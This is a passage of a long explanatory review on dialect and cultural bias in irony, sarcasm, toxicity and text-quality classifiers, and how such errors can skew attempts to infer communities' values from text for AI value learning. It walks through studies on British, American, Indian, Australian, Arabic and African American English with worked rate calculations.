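# Dialect and Cultural Bias in Classifiers That Judge Whether a Text Is Sincere

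## Why text is sorted by sincerity before values are inferred from it

A text classifier has a dialect or cultural bias when it makes more mistakes on some communities' language than on others'. A classifier is a program that scores a text for a category, such as ironic or toxic, and assigns the category when the score exceeds a set threshold. Researchers have found higher error rates on African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many, but not all, African Americans use, and on Indian English, queer speech and other community varieties. On social media, such an error may hide a harmless post. Errors also affect attempts to infer people's values from their writing, which depend on telling sincere value statements (passages in which authors assert what they take to be good, bad, right or wrong, and mean it) from irony, fiction, performance and abuse. Only software can sort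 billions of web pages this way, and if it mistakes a community's sincere statements for jokes or abuse, that community has less influence on the result.

### Writing as evidence of what people value

One reason to infer values from text comes from the study of advanced AI. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, points out that a superintelligent machine would act as its makers programmed it, which may not match what they intended, and he looks for ways to build a system that learns what to value. Yudkowsky's earlier and influential *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. In his simplest case, a man named Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition",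 in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. The proposal applies the same reasoning to what people would want if they had reflected more, and gives weight to the wishes on which different people's extrapolated volitions agree.

Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete in the text itself, and later writers have attacked its central assumption. *Position* (2026), a paper on which standards AI should follow, objects that the proposal requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that human moralities rest on any shared core, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. The dispute affects how much a lost text matters. If all moralities converged after reflection, a reader might recover one community's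 missing views from another community's writing, but otherwise nothing else can replace them.

A machine needs to know something about Fred before it can extrapolate his wishes. Yudkowsky suggested a complete readout of his brain state, or an approximate model of his mind. Nobody has such a readout, but people have written a great deal about what they admire, resent and forbid. Writing is therefore one source of evidence, alongside surveys and observed behaviour, though it records what people say now and not what they would say after reflection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) claims that today's language models already use this evidence, because the probability a model gives to the next word depends implicitly on the values that guided the people who wrote its training texts.

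Social scientists also infer values from text, though more modestly. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) built classifiers for the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, including tradition, security and benevolence, and ran them on nearly nine million Reddit posts and comments. In forums for individual US states, tradition scores rose with survey measures of conservative ideology (a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 means identical order and 0 no relation) and of religiosity (0.63). Across 32 countries and all ten values, the average correlation with questionnaires was −0.03, or almost no relation. The researchers suggest that Reddit users differ from survey respondents, or that people online react to one another in ways they don't when filling in a form. Text seems to carry some information about values, but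 it is far from a direct record of them.

Yudkowsky also held that the programmers of such an AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else. If a text collection has lost more of one community's sincere writing than another's, it departs from that principle, even if nobody intended this.

### One sentence in three settings

Consider three invented passages. The first comes from a letter to a local newspaper:

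> People who cannot pay their debts should work them off. I did, and it made an honest man of me.

A satirical column contains the same opening sentence:

> People who cannot pay their debts should work them off. The nursery has already found brooms for the toddlers.

So does a novel:

> "People who cannot pay their debts should work them off," said the Baron, and he locked the mine behind them.

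A program that looked only at the shared sentence would count all three writers as supporting forced labour as a remedy for debt. Only the letter-writer does. The columnist almost certainly holds the opposite view, and the novelist has asserted nothing; a reader learns what the Baron values and may guess from the plot what the novelist thinks of him. Confusing these cases puts false statements into the evidence. Discarding everything that looks like satire or fiction would lose useful evidence, because the column expresses a real moral conviction, though not the one it literally states.

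In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) hypothesised that an AI able to understand stories could learn the values a culture holds tacitly. Their system, Quixote, turns story plots into rewards for a program that learns by trial and error. According to Innovation Toronto, the program earns its reward by acting like the protagonist instead of the antagonist. This would keep it from imitating the Baron, provided that the passage has been identified as a story and him as its villain. This approach therefore also requires sorting text by genre first.

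### How a text classifier is made

A team that wants to separate sincere value statements from irony first collects texts, often from whatever site makes them easy to obtain. Annotators label each text as sincere or ironic, in many cases without knowing who wrote it or what the author was replying to. If they disagree, the team commonly keeps the majority's label. During training, the software computes an irony score between 0 and 1 for each text, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal weights over many rounds to reduce the difference. This gives weight to any wording that tends to appear with a label in the examples, even if the wording has nothing to do with irony. If annotators marked most passages containing a particular community's turn of phrase as ironic, the phrase will raise the irony score of every later passage that contains it.

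The team then chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. A threshold of 0.8 flags fewer sincere passages than 0.5 but misses more irony. A flagged text is lost only when a filter, a rule for discarding texts, acts on the flag. Because of the threshold, a small distortion can have a large effect. If unfamiliar dialect features add 0.2 to the score of a sincere passage, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags the passage and the filter discards it.

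The Reddit study is an example of such a sequence. Borenstein and colleagues first removed posts and comments with fewer than ten words or fewer than ten upvotes, to reduce noise from "low-quality text". They also excluded forums with fewer than 5,000 subscribers and content that was not in English. One classifier, trained on two existing collections of labelled texts, then estimated whether each remaining item expressed a given value, with a threshold of 0.5. Another estimated whether the item was for or against that value, and the researchers averaged the results for each forum. No step checked for sincerity, and the ten-word minimum would have excluded even short, direct statements of values such as "Honour thy father and thy mother."

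The errors that Borenstein and colleagues list include a tip advising motorists to reverse at speed past speed cameras so that the police will repay their fines. The classifier scored it as supporting conformity. It scored another line, which begins "God forbid you pay someone" and is about paying for content you enjoy, as opposing pleasure. Borenstein and colleagues present both simply as misclassifications, but the tip is plainly a joke and the second line reads as sarcasm. Both texts should have been checked for sincerity before the classifier judged whether they were for or against a value.

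### False-positive rate and retention rate

Two rates describe how a filter affects a community's writing. The false-positive rate is the share of texts outside a category that the classifier puts in it, such as the share of sincere passages that an irony classifier flags as ironic. The retention rate is the share of a group's texts that remains after filtering. Suppose that communities A and B each contribute 1,000 passages, of which 900 are sincere and 100 are ironic.

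| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic passages flagged (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Sincere passages flagged by mistake (of 900) | 45 | 180 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Passages kept (of 1,000) | 875 | 740 |
| Retention rate | 87.5% | 74% |

The filter leaves 855 sincere statements from A and 720 from B. The communities began with equal shares, but B now supplies about 46 per cent of the sincere statements. A test on both sets together would show 87 per cent accuracy, which might satisfy the tester but would hide the difference between 93.5 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B.

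A low retention rate does not prove that a classifier is biased. If *s* is the share of a community's passages that are sincere, FPR the false-positive rate and TPR the share of ironic passages that the classifier correctly flags, then

$$\text{retention} = 1 - [\,s \cdot \text{FPR} + (1 - s) \cdot \text{TPR}\,]$$

Suppose a third community jokes more, so that only 700 of its 1,000 passages are sincere, and the classifier treats it exactly as it treats A. It flags 35 sincere passages and 240 ironic ones, so retention falls to 72.5 per cent. That is lower than B's, even though the classifier wrongly flags sincere passages at the same rate as it does for A. Studies that report only how much of each group's text a filter removed cannot distinguish the two situations. Doing so requires readers who understand the discarded passages to establish which were sincere.

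### Ironic, toxic, insincere, low in quality

Classifiers exist for several judgements that sound alike and come apart in practice.

Loakman, Maladry and Lin (2023), in *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot*, report a broad consensus in language research that a speaker using verbal irony means the opposite of what they literally say, and that sarcasm is traditionally a kind of irony that ridicules someone. Recognising irony can require knowledge shared only within a particular group. One of their examples is a remark about learning that something can be 80 per cent halal, which is ironic only to a reader who knows that food is normally either halal or not.

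Toxicity, the usual term in content moderation, concerns whether a text insults, threatens or demeans others. "You're an idiot", which Loakman and colleagues give as an example of non-sarcastic language, is toxic but sincere. A dry ironic compliment may contain no hostile words.

Insincerity, in the narrow sense, depends on the writer's intention. A paid reviewer who praises a hotel he has never visited does not mean what he writes and hopes nobody notices, whereas an ironist usually hopes the audience will notice. A novelist writing a villain's speech is neither deceiving readers nor being ironic, because she is not asserting anything in her own voice.

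Builders of text collections mostly use "quality" to describe a text's form. Their rules remove spam, garbled text, fragments and writing that differs too much from edited prose. These rules may therefore remove a wholly sincere prayer for its many spelling mistakes and keep flawless advertising copy.

Even the best-defined of these judgements often has no single right answer. In *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) note that "Yeah, right" can be sincere agreement or sarcastic dismissal, depending on context, and that annotators regularly disagree on such material. The paper treats detecting offensive tone as a separate task from detecting sarcasm. It also cites a study in which GPT-4, a 2023 language model, roughly matched humans on sentiment but still had trouble with sarcasm.

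Most of the available measurements of dialect bias concern toxicity and text quality. They bear on sincerity most directly when a team uses a toxicity or quality score as a stand-in for sincerity and discards texts on that basis before estimating values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, did something close to this in a study of values in posts on X. They used the language model GPT-4o to rate how comprehensible each post was, based on criteria that included readability, coherence, spam and how much context a reader would need, so that annotators would not have to label posts most of them could not understand. Of 142,652 posts, 89,383 passed, or about 63 per cent. Three of the researchers then checked a sample balanced between comprehensible and incomprehensible posts, and found that the model had rejected 30.5 per cent of the posts that most of the three found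 comprehensible. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as comprehensible depends on a reader's background, but they do not report error rates by dialect. Their test therefore shows that a quality filter can discard many intelligible posts before values are estimated, but not whether it discards more from one community than from another.

The other circumstance is that the two kinds of error share a cause. Annotators who do not know a variety may misjudge its insults and its jokes for the same reason, and a model that has seen few examples of the variety may do badly at both. A finding about toxicity then gives some reason to expect a similar error about sincerity, but not enough to predict its size or perhaps even its direction, since a reader could mistake friendly mockery for sincere abuse or a solemn oath for a joke.

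### Where bias can enter

No published study appears to follow one collection of text from its speakers to an estimate of their values, so the evidence for each stage comes from different sources. Bias can begin with how people speak. Communities differ in how often they tease or exaggerate, and in the register (the way of speaking suited to a situation) they use for serious matters. If a sermon in one community sounds like a performance to outsiders, they may misjudge its sincerity before any software is involved.

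Labels can add further distortion because annotators bring their own experience to what they read. When Epstein and colleagues asked 1,079 people which of Schwartz's values a set of posts expressed, the average rank correlation between two people's answers was only 0.20. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value tended to differ from those who didn't in how much they saw it in other people's posts. The experiment didn't test judgments of irony, but it gives little reason to treat a majority label as neutral.

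A model trained on the annotators' labels can then learn their habits as a general rule, and it can work poorly on language varieties that were rare in its examples. The threshold determines how many of the resulting errors become flags. Once flagged texts are removed, anyone who receives only the filtered collection can't undo those errors, and several filters in a row can turn small gaps into a larger one.

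Bias can enter last when values are estimated from the passages that passed the filters. If an analyst pools these passages, each community influences the estimate in proportion to how much of its text remains. Averaging within each community first, as Borenstein and colleagues did for each forum, removes this dependence on volume, but it cannot restore the kinds of statements that the filters removed.

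## Irony, sarcasm and humour judged across cultures

Detecting irony and sarcasm is the classifier task closest to judging sincerity, and in a few studies researchers asked writers which of their own remarks they had meant sincerely. Readers from a different background mistake sincere remarks for sarcasm and sarcasm for sincerity. It is much less certain whether classifiers flag one community's sincere writing as sarcastic more often than another's, because the usual scores combine the two kinds of error. None of the studies used texts chosen for their moral content, so the findings bear directly on sincerity but not specifically on value statements.

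### Why irony depends on shared knowledge

The joke about food that is 80 per cent halal works only for readers who know the rule it breaks. *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (Oprea and Magdy, 2020) shows that most linguistic theories of sarcasm require some knowledge of this kind. On Paul Grice's account, someone who calls a terrible film great is openly saying something false and expects the listener to notice this and infer the opposite. A listener who knows nothing about the film cannot tell that the statement is false. Other theorists stress shared norms. If Alice says "Brilliant job!" to Bob over a cake he forgot in the oven, the sarcasm works only if Bob agrees that cakes should not be overbaked.

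Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected to the first account. The listener needs to know what the speaker thinks of the film to recognise the sarcasm, so the remark can't be a way of telling the listener what the speaker thinks. They concluded that the speaker is expressing an attitude to the words themselves, by echoing the earlier hope of seeing a great film. The need to know the speaker's opinion first is also a problem for anyone who infers values from text. A friend recognises irony partly by knowing the writer's opinions, but a program used to infer strangers' opinions from their posts lacks that knowledge. It has to rely on exaggeration, punctuation and other clues in the wording, which differ between communities.

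Readers can understand every word of a text and still miss its sarcasm if they do not know the circumstances behind it. In *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?* (Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2016), two Indian linguists labelled American tweets. One read "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours". American annotators had called it sarcastic, but the linguists took it literally because they did not consider a long commute or the possibility that "sent home" meant losing the job. They also labelled a complaint about working on a sunny day as sincere because, given the temperatures in India, they were unsure whether sunshine counts as pleasant.

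Politeness conventions can cause the opposite mistake, in which an outsider hears mockery in sincere gratitude. Joshi and colleagues cite the linguist Deborah Tannen's observation that a guest's thanks to a host may sound polite in one culture and sarcastic in another. If a filter removes whatever looks ironic, this is the error that matters most.

### What authors meant and what readers perceived

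Irony can be intended by the author or perceived by a reader. Anyone who wants to know what a writer values needs labels for intended irony, but most collections of labelled text record perceived irony or rely on hashtags such as #sarcasm. Hashtags come from authors but are also unreliable, since a person may write "#sarcasm annoys me!" and mean it.

In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) compared the two methods on 1,832 tweets from an older collection. Of the 831 tweets that had carried a sarcasm hashtag, annotators who saw the text without the tag labelled 486, or 58 per cent, as not sarcastic. Either many users applied the tag loosely or the annotators missed a great deal of sarcasm, and the comparison doesn't show which.

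To avoid both problems, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. For each sarcastic tweet, the author explained what made it sarcastic and rewrote it to say the same thing plainly. A linguist removed cases with unclear explanations. The final collection had 4,484 tweets, 777 of them sarcastic, and 97 per cent of the contributors were from Britain or the United States. Three outside readers then labelled each tweet in a test set, and the majority decided its label. Oprea and Magdy used readers of the same gender and from the same country to limit differences in what they understood by sarcasm.

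Even so, the readers called 50 of 372 sincere tweets sarcastic, a false-positive rate of 13 per cent, and missed 26 of 87 sarcastic ones. "Sincere" here means only that the author declared the tweet not sarcastic. Because sincere tweets were much more common, those 50 mistakes made up 45 per cent of the tweets the readers called sarcastic.

Researchers usually summarise such results with an F-score. If precision *p* is the share of flagged texts that really are sarcastic, and recall *r* is the share of sarcastic texts that receive a flag, then

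$$F = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

The readers had an F-score of 0.616. The best classifier of the time scored 0.364 on the same tweets, although similar programs had reached 0.874 on collections labelled in other ways. The published precision and recall imply that the best classifier wrongly flagged roughly 60 per cent of the sincere tweets as sarcastic. Another classifier, with an F-score of 0.318, wrongly flagged only about 11 per cent of them but caught far less sarcasm. A team that chose between the two by F-score would have picked the one that misjudged far more sincere tweets.

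Later systems closed the gap with human readers. *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) had five native speakers judge each of 1,400 English texts that their writers had labelled as sarcastic or sincere. The speakers' majority vote had an F1 score of 0.613 for detecting sarcasm, and the best competing system scored 0.605. The majority recognised 161 of the 200 sarcastic texts, against the system's 128, but mistook 164 of the 1,200 sincere texts for sarcasm, against the system's 95. The system was therefore the better filter for someone who wants to keep as many sincere statements as possible, at least from writers like these.

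Author labels also have faults. One text in this collection, by someone who lost a follower after mentioning an illness, ends "Dontcha love Twitter". Its author labelled it non-sarcastic, but the readers and the classifier judged it sarcastic, probably correctly. People who pick their own examples may also choose unusually clear ones, or forget that a mostly serious post ends with a sarcastic remark.

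### Which readers misjudge, and what context repairs

In a 2020 experiment, Oprea and Magdy tested whether misreadings depend on the reader. Thirty British women and thirty American men, all aged 25 to 34, each supplied one sarcastic and three sincere tweets. Three readers from each of six groups labelled every tweet. The first group matched the tweet's author in gender, age, country and native language. Four other groups each differed in one of these traits, and the sixth differed in gender, age and country. Readers first saw only the text. In a second round, readers followed a link to Twitter, where they could look at the author's profile and surrounding tweets.

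Native language made a difference for both sets of tweets. Readers fluent in English who had grown up with another language recognised about as much of the sarcasm as the matched readers, but they more often mistook sincere tweets for sarcastic ones. Their precision was 0.491 against 0.648 on the British women's tweets, and 0.355 against 0.460 on the American men's. British women over 45 made the same mistake with younger British women's tweets, whereas older American men judged younger American men's tweets about as well as younger American men did. Young American women recognised 63 per cent of the sarcasm in the American men's tweets, while young American men recognised 51 per cent. The paper's abstract lists country among the influential variables, yet neither comparison between British and American readers was significant.

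With 270 judgements of sincere tweets in each cell, the published precision and recall imply the following false-positive rates:

| Authors | Readers | Text only | With profile and other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| British women | Same background | 11% | 18% |
| British women | Fluent non-native speakers | 21% | 24% |
| American men | Same background | 20% | 26% |
| American men | Fluent non-native speakers | 33% | 32% |

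Oprea and Magdy report that context removed the significant effect of native language. The gap did narrow, but the table suggests that this was only partly because non-native readers improved. They caught more sarcasm once they could see the profile, but they misread sincere tweets about as often as before. The gap in false positives shrank mostly because the matched readers misread more sincere tweets, perhaps because people who are invited to look for clues tend to find some. The effect of age among British women persisted even with context.

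The experiment gives good reason to expect that people labelling an unfamiliar kind of English will see too much sarcasm in it. Although the readers varied, all the authors were British or American, so the experiment didn't test cases such as an American labelling a Nigerian's posts.

### Irony labels from several countries

*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) contains 18,778 short exchanges from Reddit and Twitter, each a post with a reply. They cover 25 national varieties of nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Spanish and English. A total of 506 annotators judged whether the replies were ironic, with about five annotators for each exchange. The collection preserves every annotator's answer along with their age, gender, nationality and other details. Nobody asked the people who wrote the replies whether they meant them ironically, so the labels record only perceived irony.

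To find out whether people disagree along group lines, Casola and colleagues used a polarization index:

$$P(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{w=1}^{k} a(G_w)\,\bigl(1-a(G)\bigr)$$

Here *i* is one exchange, *k* is the number of groups, *G_w* is the set of annotators in group *w*, and *G* is everyone who labelled the exchange. The function *a* measures agreement, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. With two possible labels, it equals (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the share who chose "ironic". The equation for *a* printed in the paper reverses this scale, but its worked examples fit only the version given here. The index is high when annotators agree within each group but the groups disagree with each other.

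Suppose an Indian annotator calls a reply ironic and four annotators from other countries all call it sincere. Each of the two groups is unanimous, so both have *a* = 1. Overall, one person in five chose "ironic", which gives *a*(*G*) = (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. The index is therefore

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,1 \times 0.64 + 1 \times 0.64\,] = 0.64$$

If two of the four outsiders had agreed with the Indian annotator, their group would be evenly split, with *a* = 0, and overall agreement would fall to 0.04. The index would then be ½ × 0.96 = 0.48.

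The example also shows a weakness in the index. A group with only one annotator always agrees with itself, and in the English data each exchange had on average about one annotator from each country, so even arbitrary groups will appear polarized. Casola and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation on random groups of the same sizes. For nationality in English, the index was 0.26 for the real groups and 0.25 for the random ones. The differences were equally small in German and Spanish, but larger in French (0.20 against 0.17) and Portuguese (0.23 against 0.20). Age and ethnicity divided the annotators of the English data more than nationality did, each with an index of 0.25 for the real groups and 0.21 for the random ones.

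The results differ for some combinations of reader and text. The next table covers English replies that most annotators of a given nationality called ironic, and shows how far those annotators and everyone else split into opposing groups.

| Annotators' nationality | US texts | British texts | Australian texts | Irish texts | Indian texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
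| British | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Australian | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Irish | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Indian | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | **0.50** |

The highest value, 0.50, is for Indian texts that Indian annotators found ironic. American annotators disagreed most with the others over British texts, and British annotators over Indian ones, so there is little support for the similar tendency that Casola and colleagues see in how these two groups judge their own varieties. Values were also high for Indian texts that Australian or British annotators found ironic, so part of the 0.50 may be because these texts divide readers of any nationality. Unlike the overall values, these have no random comparison.

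If the result does reflect Indian humour that outsiders don't recognise, it concerns only missed irony, because the calculation starts from replies that Indian annotators called ironic and leaves out those they called sincere. An outsider who took the ironic replies as sincere would add false statements to the evidence about Indian values, but would not remove true ones.

*EPIC*, by Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, appears to analyse the same material as the English part of MultiPICo, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. *EPIC* has 3,000 exchanges and 74 annotators, while the English part of MultiPICo has 2,999 and 74. Frenda and colleagues measured how well the majority label represents each annotator using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when two sets of labels are identical. Indian annotators had an average kappa of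 0.413 with the majority and Irish annotators 0.500, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). Annotators who described themselves as Asian agreed with the majority less than white annotators did (0.414 against 0.493), a statistically significant difference.

Majority voting explains some of this, since with one annotator from each of five countries, four outsiders can outvote the Indian reader even on an Indian text. The recruitment platform also had no annotators living in India, so Frenda and colleagues hired Indian nationals abroad, which may understate the cultural distance. But when they trained a separate model on each nationality's labels, any two models agreed on 88 to 97 per cent of the test exchanges, so the cultural differences in the labels seem real but modest.

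After a language model had sorted the exchanges by topic, Frenda and colleagues also found more disagreement about exchanges on labour, lifestyle and politics than about those on health and the arts. This is a problem for studying values, because people often state moral convictions when they write about work and politics.

### Sarcasm classifiers for Australian, Indian and British English

Disagreement among readers biases a classifier only if the classifier learns it, so tests of classifiers matter more than tests of people. Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) built such a test, *BESSTIE*, for Australian, Indian and British English, using Reddit comments from forums such as r/melbourne, r/India and r/GreatBritishMemes. They trained nine language models to detect sarcasm and tested each on the same variety it was trained on. The average F-score was 0.62 for Australian, 0.58 for British and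 0.56 for Indian English.

It is tempting to conclude that the models mistake sincere Indian comments for sarcasm. But the three sets of comments contained very different amounts of it. The annotators found sarcasm in 42 per cent of the Australian comments, 22 per cent of the British and 13 per cent of the Indian. An F-score depends on that share, even if a classifier treats everyone alike. Imagine a classifier that catches 70 per cent of sarcastic comments and wrongly flags 20 per cent of sincere ones in each variety. Srirag and colleagues used a macro-averaged F-score, which is the mean of one F-score for finding sarcastic texts and another for finding sincere texts. On that measure the imaginary classifier would obtain:

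| Variety | Sarcastic share | Sincere comments flagged | Macro-averaged F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 42% | 20% | 0.75 |
| British | 22% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Indian | 13% | 20% | 0.66 |

The order is the same as in the real results, and the gap between Australian and Indian English is wider than the real one. The pattern that Srirag and colleagues observed could therefore come from a model that treats the varieties equally, or from one that misses Indian sarcasm but leaves sincere comments alone. In an extreme case from the *MultiPICo* tests, a language model called PolyLM never labelled a French reply as ironic unless it received examples first. Without them, its F-score for irony was zero, although it flagged no sincere text. Showing that a classifier over-flags sincere Indian English would require the number of sincere Indian comments it flagged, which the averages don't include.

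The shares of texts labelled sarcastic are uncertain because one main annotator labelled each variety. A lower share for India may mean that Indians were less sarcastic in the chosen forums or that the Indian annotator labelled sarcasm more strictly. A second annotator checked 50 texts per variety and agreed with the first only moderately on sarcasm, with a kappa of 0.47 for Australian, 0.51 for Indian and 0.63 for British English. If the shares are roughly right, retention rates would be no better a guide than F-scores, because even a perfect sarcasm filter would remove a much larger share of the Australian comments than of the Indian ones.

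Srirag and colleagues also examined why Mistral, one of their best models, made mistakes. In 90 misclassified Indian texts they counted 97 dialect features, meaning words or constructions that differ from standard English. They found 9 in 70 Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. This fits the idea that dialect causes errors, but the count covers sentiment as well as sarcasm, and correctly classified Indian texts may have just as many dialect features. When the researchers trained Mistral on one variety of English, its sarcasm score rose for that variety and fell for the others, which is a stronger sign that sarcasm is local.

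In a follow-up, *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) tested directly for missed sarcasm, using 150 sarcastic texts each from the Australian and Indian parts of BESSTIE and 150 American ones from another collection. Without special instructions, the language model Gemma 3 recognised 97 per cent of the American sarcasm, 70 per cent of the Australian and 59 per cent of the Indian. The model could also reply that it needed more context, which it did for 43 Indian texts and 9 Australian ones. It called only 18 Indian texts sincere, compared with 36 Australian ones. Differences between the sets of texts may explain some of this, since the Australian texts averaged 48 words and the Indian ones 14.

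Singh and colleagues then had the model work through five steps, which included separating genuine beliefs from pretended ones and checking a first guess against the context. Recognition rose to 94 per cent for Australian and 91 per cent for Indian texts. But every text in the test was sarcastic, so a model that called everything sarcastic would have scored 100 per cent. The instructions may have improved the model's understanding, or they may have made it more likely to label any text sarcastic, including those by sincere writers. The study used small models, with 12 and 3 billion parameters, so its figures can't be assumed to hold for the much larger systems of 2026.

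### When outsiders supply the labels

Concern about cultural bias rests partly on the assumption that a classifier trained on outsiders' labels will perform worse than one trained on insiders' labels. Joshi and colleagues tested this most directly, and their result was milder than one might expect. They had two Indian linguists label 2,278 American tweets and 5,854 American forum posts that American annotators had already labelled. The linguists agreed with each other more than with the Americans. On the tweets, their kappa with each other was 0.69, and each linguist's kappa with the American labels was about 0.5.

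The linguists' errors differed between tweets and forum posts. Of the tweets that the Americans considered non-sarcastic, one linguist marked 22 per cent as sarcastic and the other 20 per cent. On the longer forum posts those rates fell to 7 and about 10 per cent, but the linguists missed far more of the sarcasm (33 and 59 per cent). Joshi and colleagues suggest that sarcasm is easy to overlook when it is a small part of a long post. The direction of an outsider's error may therefore depend on the kind of text, so it is risky to apply a rate measured on tweets to essays or sermons.

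The researchers next trained simple word-counting classifiers, some on the American labels and some on the Indian ones, and tested them all against the American labels. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random sarcastic text higher than a random non-sarcastic one, with 0.5 being chance. With Indian training labels, the AUC fell from 0.816 to 0.771 on tweets and from 0.734 to 0.669 on forum posts. Neither drop was statistically significant.

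Training might plausibly soften the damage, because annotator mistakes that follow no pattern in the wording partly cancel out over thousands of examples, though mistakes tied to a particular phrase do not. The experiment is too small to settle the matter. Both drops were non-trivial, and a non-significant result with two annotators doesn't show that the effect is zero. The outside annotators were also from India and the text from the United States, which is the reverse of the case that matters most here. An overall AUC would not reveal extra errors on a minority's texts.

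Some of the reference labels may also be wrong, because the tweets come from the collection in which Oprea and Magdy found that annotators had rejected 58 per cent of the tweeters' sarcasm hashtags. The Indian linguists may sometimes have been right when they saw sarcasm and the Americans didn't.

### Arabic sarcasm and other languages

Much of this evidence compares people who read English. Arabic provides a different test because its varieties can differ considerably from country to country. Abu Farha and colleagues also compared people and machines on 1,400 Arabic texts, again labelled by their writers. The majority vote of five native speakers reached an F-score of 0.665, and the best system reached 0.563. This gap of about 0.10 compares with less than 0.01 in English.

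The result was different in a second task, which presented a sarcastic text alongside its author's own plain version and asked which was sarcastic. In Arabic, people chose correctly 93.5 per cent of the time and the best system 93 per cent. In English, people did clearly better than the best system, with 97 per cent against 87. The Arabic system seems to have been able to tell sarcasm from sincerity when it could compare both versions, but much less able to when it had to judge one text alone, as a filter for web text always has to.

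Even native speakers may misjudge sarcasm in a dialect they don't know well. Abu Farha and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, which found that readers' familiarity with a text's Arabic dialect affects how well they understand its sarcasm. Describing an annotator only as "an Arabic speaker" could therefore hide a mismatch between annotator and text, just as "an English speaker" could. The Arabic part of *MultiPICo* can't be used to measure this effect. Its texts come from Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and Yemen, but Casola and colleagues could not recruit enough annotators from those countries, so they accepted native Arabic speakers from anywhere.

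Their tests of language models also don't show a simple division between Western and other languages. Given no examples to learn from, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored 0.567 for irony in Arabic, 0.481 in English, 0.475 in Hindi and only 0.152 in Dutch, its lowest score, measured against the annotators' majority judgement. The share of irony was fairly similar in these languages, between 27 and 35 per cent, so base rates explain less here than in BESSTIE. In every language tested except Hindi, the model's answers were closer to those of younger annotators than older ones, so a classifier can also represent a community's older members less well.

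Canadian annotators tended to agree with French ones about French replies that were obvious jokes, such as a pun on "Salon de l'herbe" in answer to a post about going to Amsterdam. Readers can recognise such wordplay from the text alone, whereas interpreting the tweet about being sent home from work required knowing facts about the writer's life.

These collections distinguish varieties of English only by country. *MultiPICo* and *EPIC* treat American English as a single variety, and only 3 of their 74 English-language annotators described themselves as Black. BESSTIE contains no American text. A classifier could perform well on all of them and still misjudge AAE. The available measurements for AAE come mainly from work on toxicity and emotion.

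## African American English in toxicity and emotion classifiers

Since 2019, researchers have found that several toxicity classifiers flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive or abusive about twice as often as other tweets. Swear words explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Some more recent language models have made similar mistakes when judging anger, but these results do not show how well the leading models of 2026 judge AAE. The evidence concerns toxicity and emotion, not sincerity, so it matters for an estimate of values only when a team uses toxicity or emotion scores to decide which statements to keep or how to interpret them.

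### How a moral claim can sound in AAE

African American English has its own grammatical rules. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes several of them with examples. An unchanged "be" marks a habit, so "I be at the office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. Speakers can leave out "is" or "are" (forms of the copula), as in "They walking too fast". Several negatives in one sentence reinforce each other instead of cancelling out, so "He dont want no teacher yelling at him" means he doesn't want a teacher yelling at him. Usage varies by region and generation.

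Other features of African American English are ways of using language, such as signifying and playing the dozens. In the early 1970s the anthropologist Claudia Mitchell-Kernan described signifying as making a point indirectly, so that listeners must work it out from what they know about the speaker and the situation. The linguist Geneva Smitherman stressed its humour, in which the speaker teases or insults the listener, sometimes to make a point and sometimes just for fun. Playing the dozens is a contest in which people trade insults, often about each other's mothers. The insults are not meant literally, and players normally keep them too absurd to be true.

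A sincere moral claim can take any of these forms, as some invented examples show:

| Form | Example | Moral claim |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | "They be feeding folks every Sunday, like a church should." | A church should feed people regularly |
| Dropped copula | "You wrong for leaving that boy by himself." | It was wrong to leave the boy alone |
| Multiple negation | "Don't nobody deserve to go hungry." | Nobody deserves to go hungry |
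| Signifying | "Mama must have moved, because some people can't find her house." (to a brother who never visits) | Grown children should visit their mother |
| The dozens | "Your mama so stingy, she charge the preacher for water." (to a friend who won't share his lunch) | People should share |

The first three speakers state a value outright, but a program that handled the grammar badly could still misinterpret it. If it treated the two negatives in the third example as cancelling out, it would interpret the sentence to mean that somebody does deserve to go hungry. The last two speakers, like a satirist, express a value by saying something they know is false, so a filter that discarded non-literal text would discard that value too.

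### How researchers find AAE in millions of tweets

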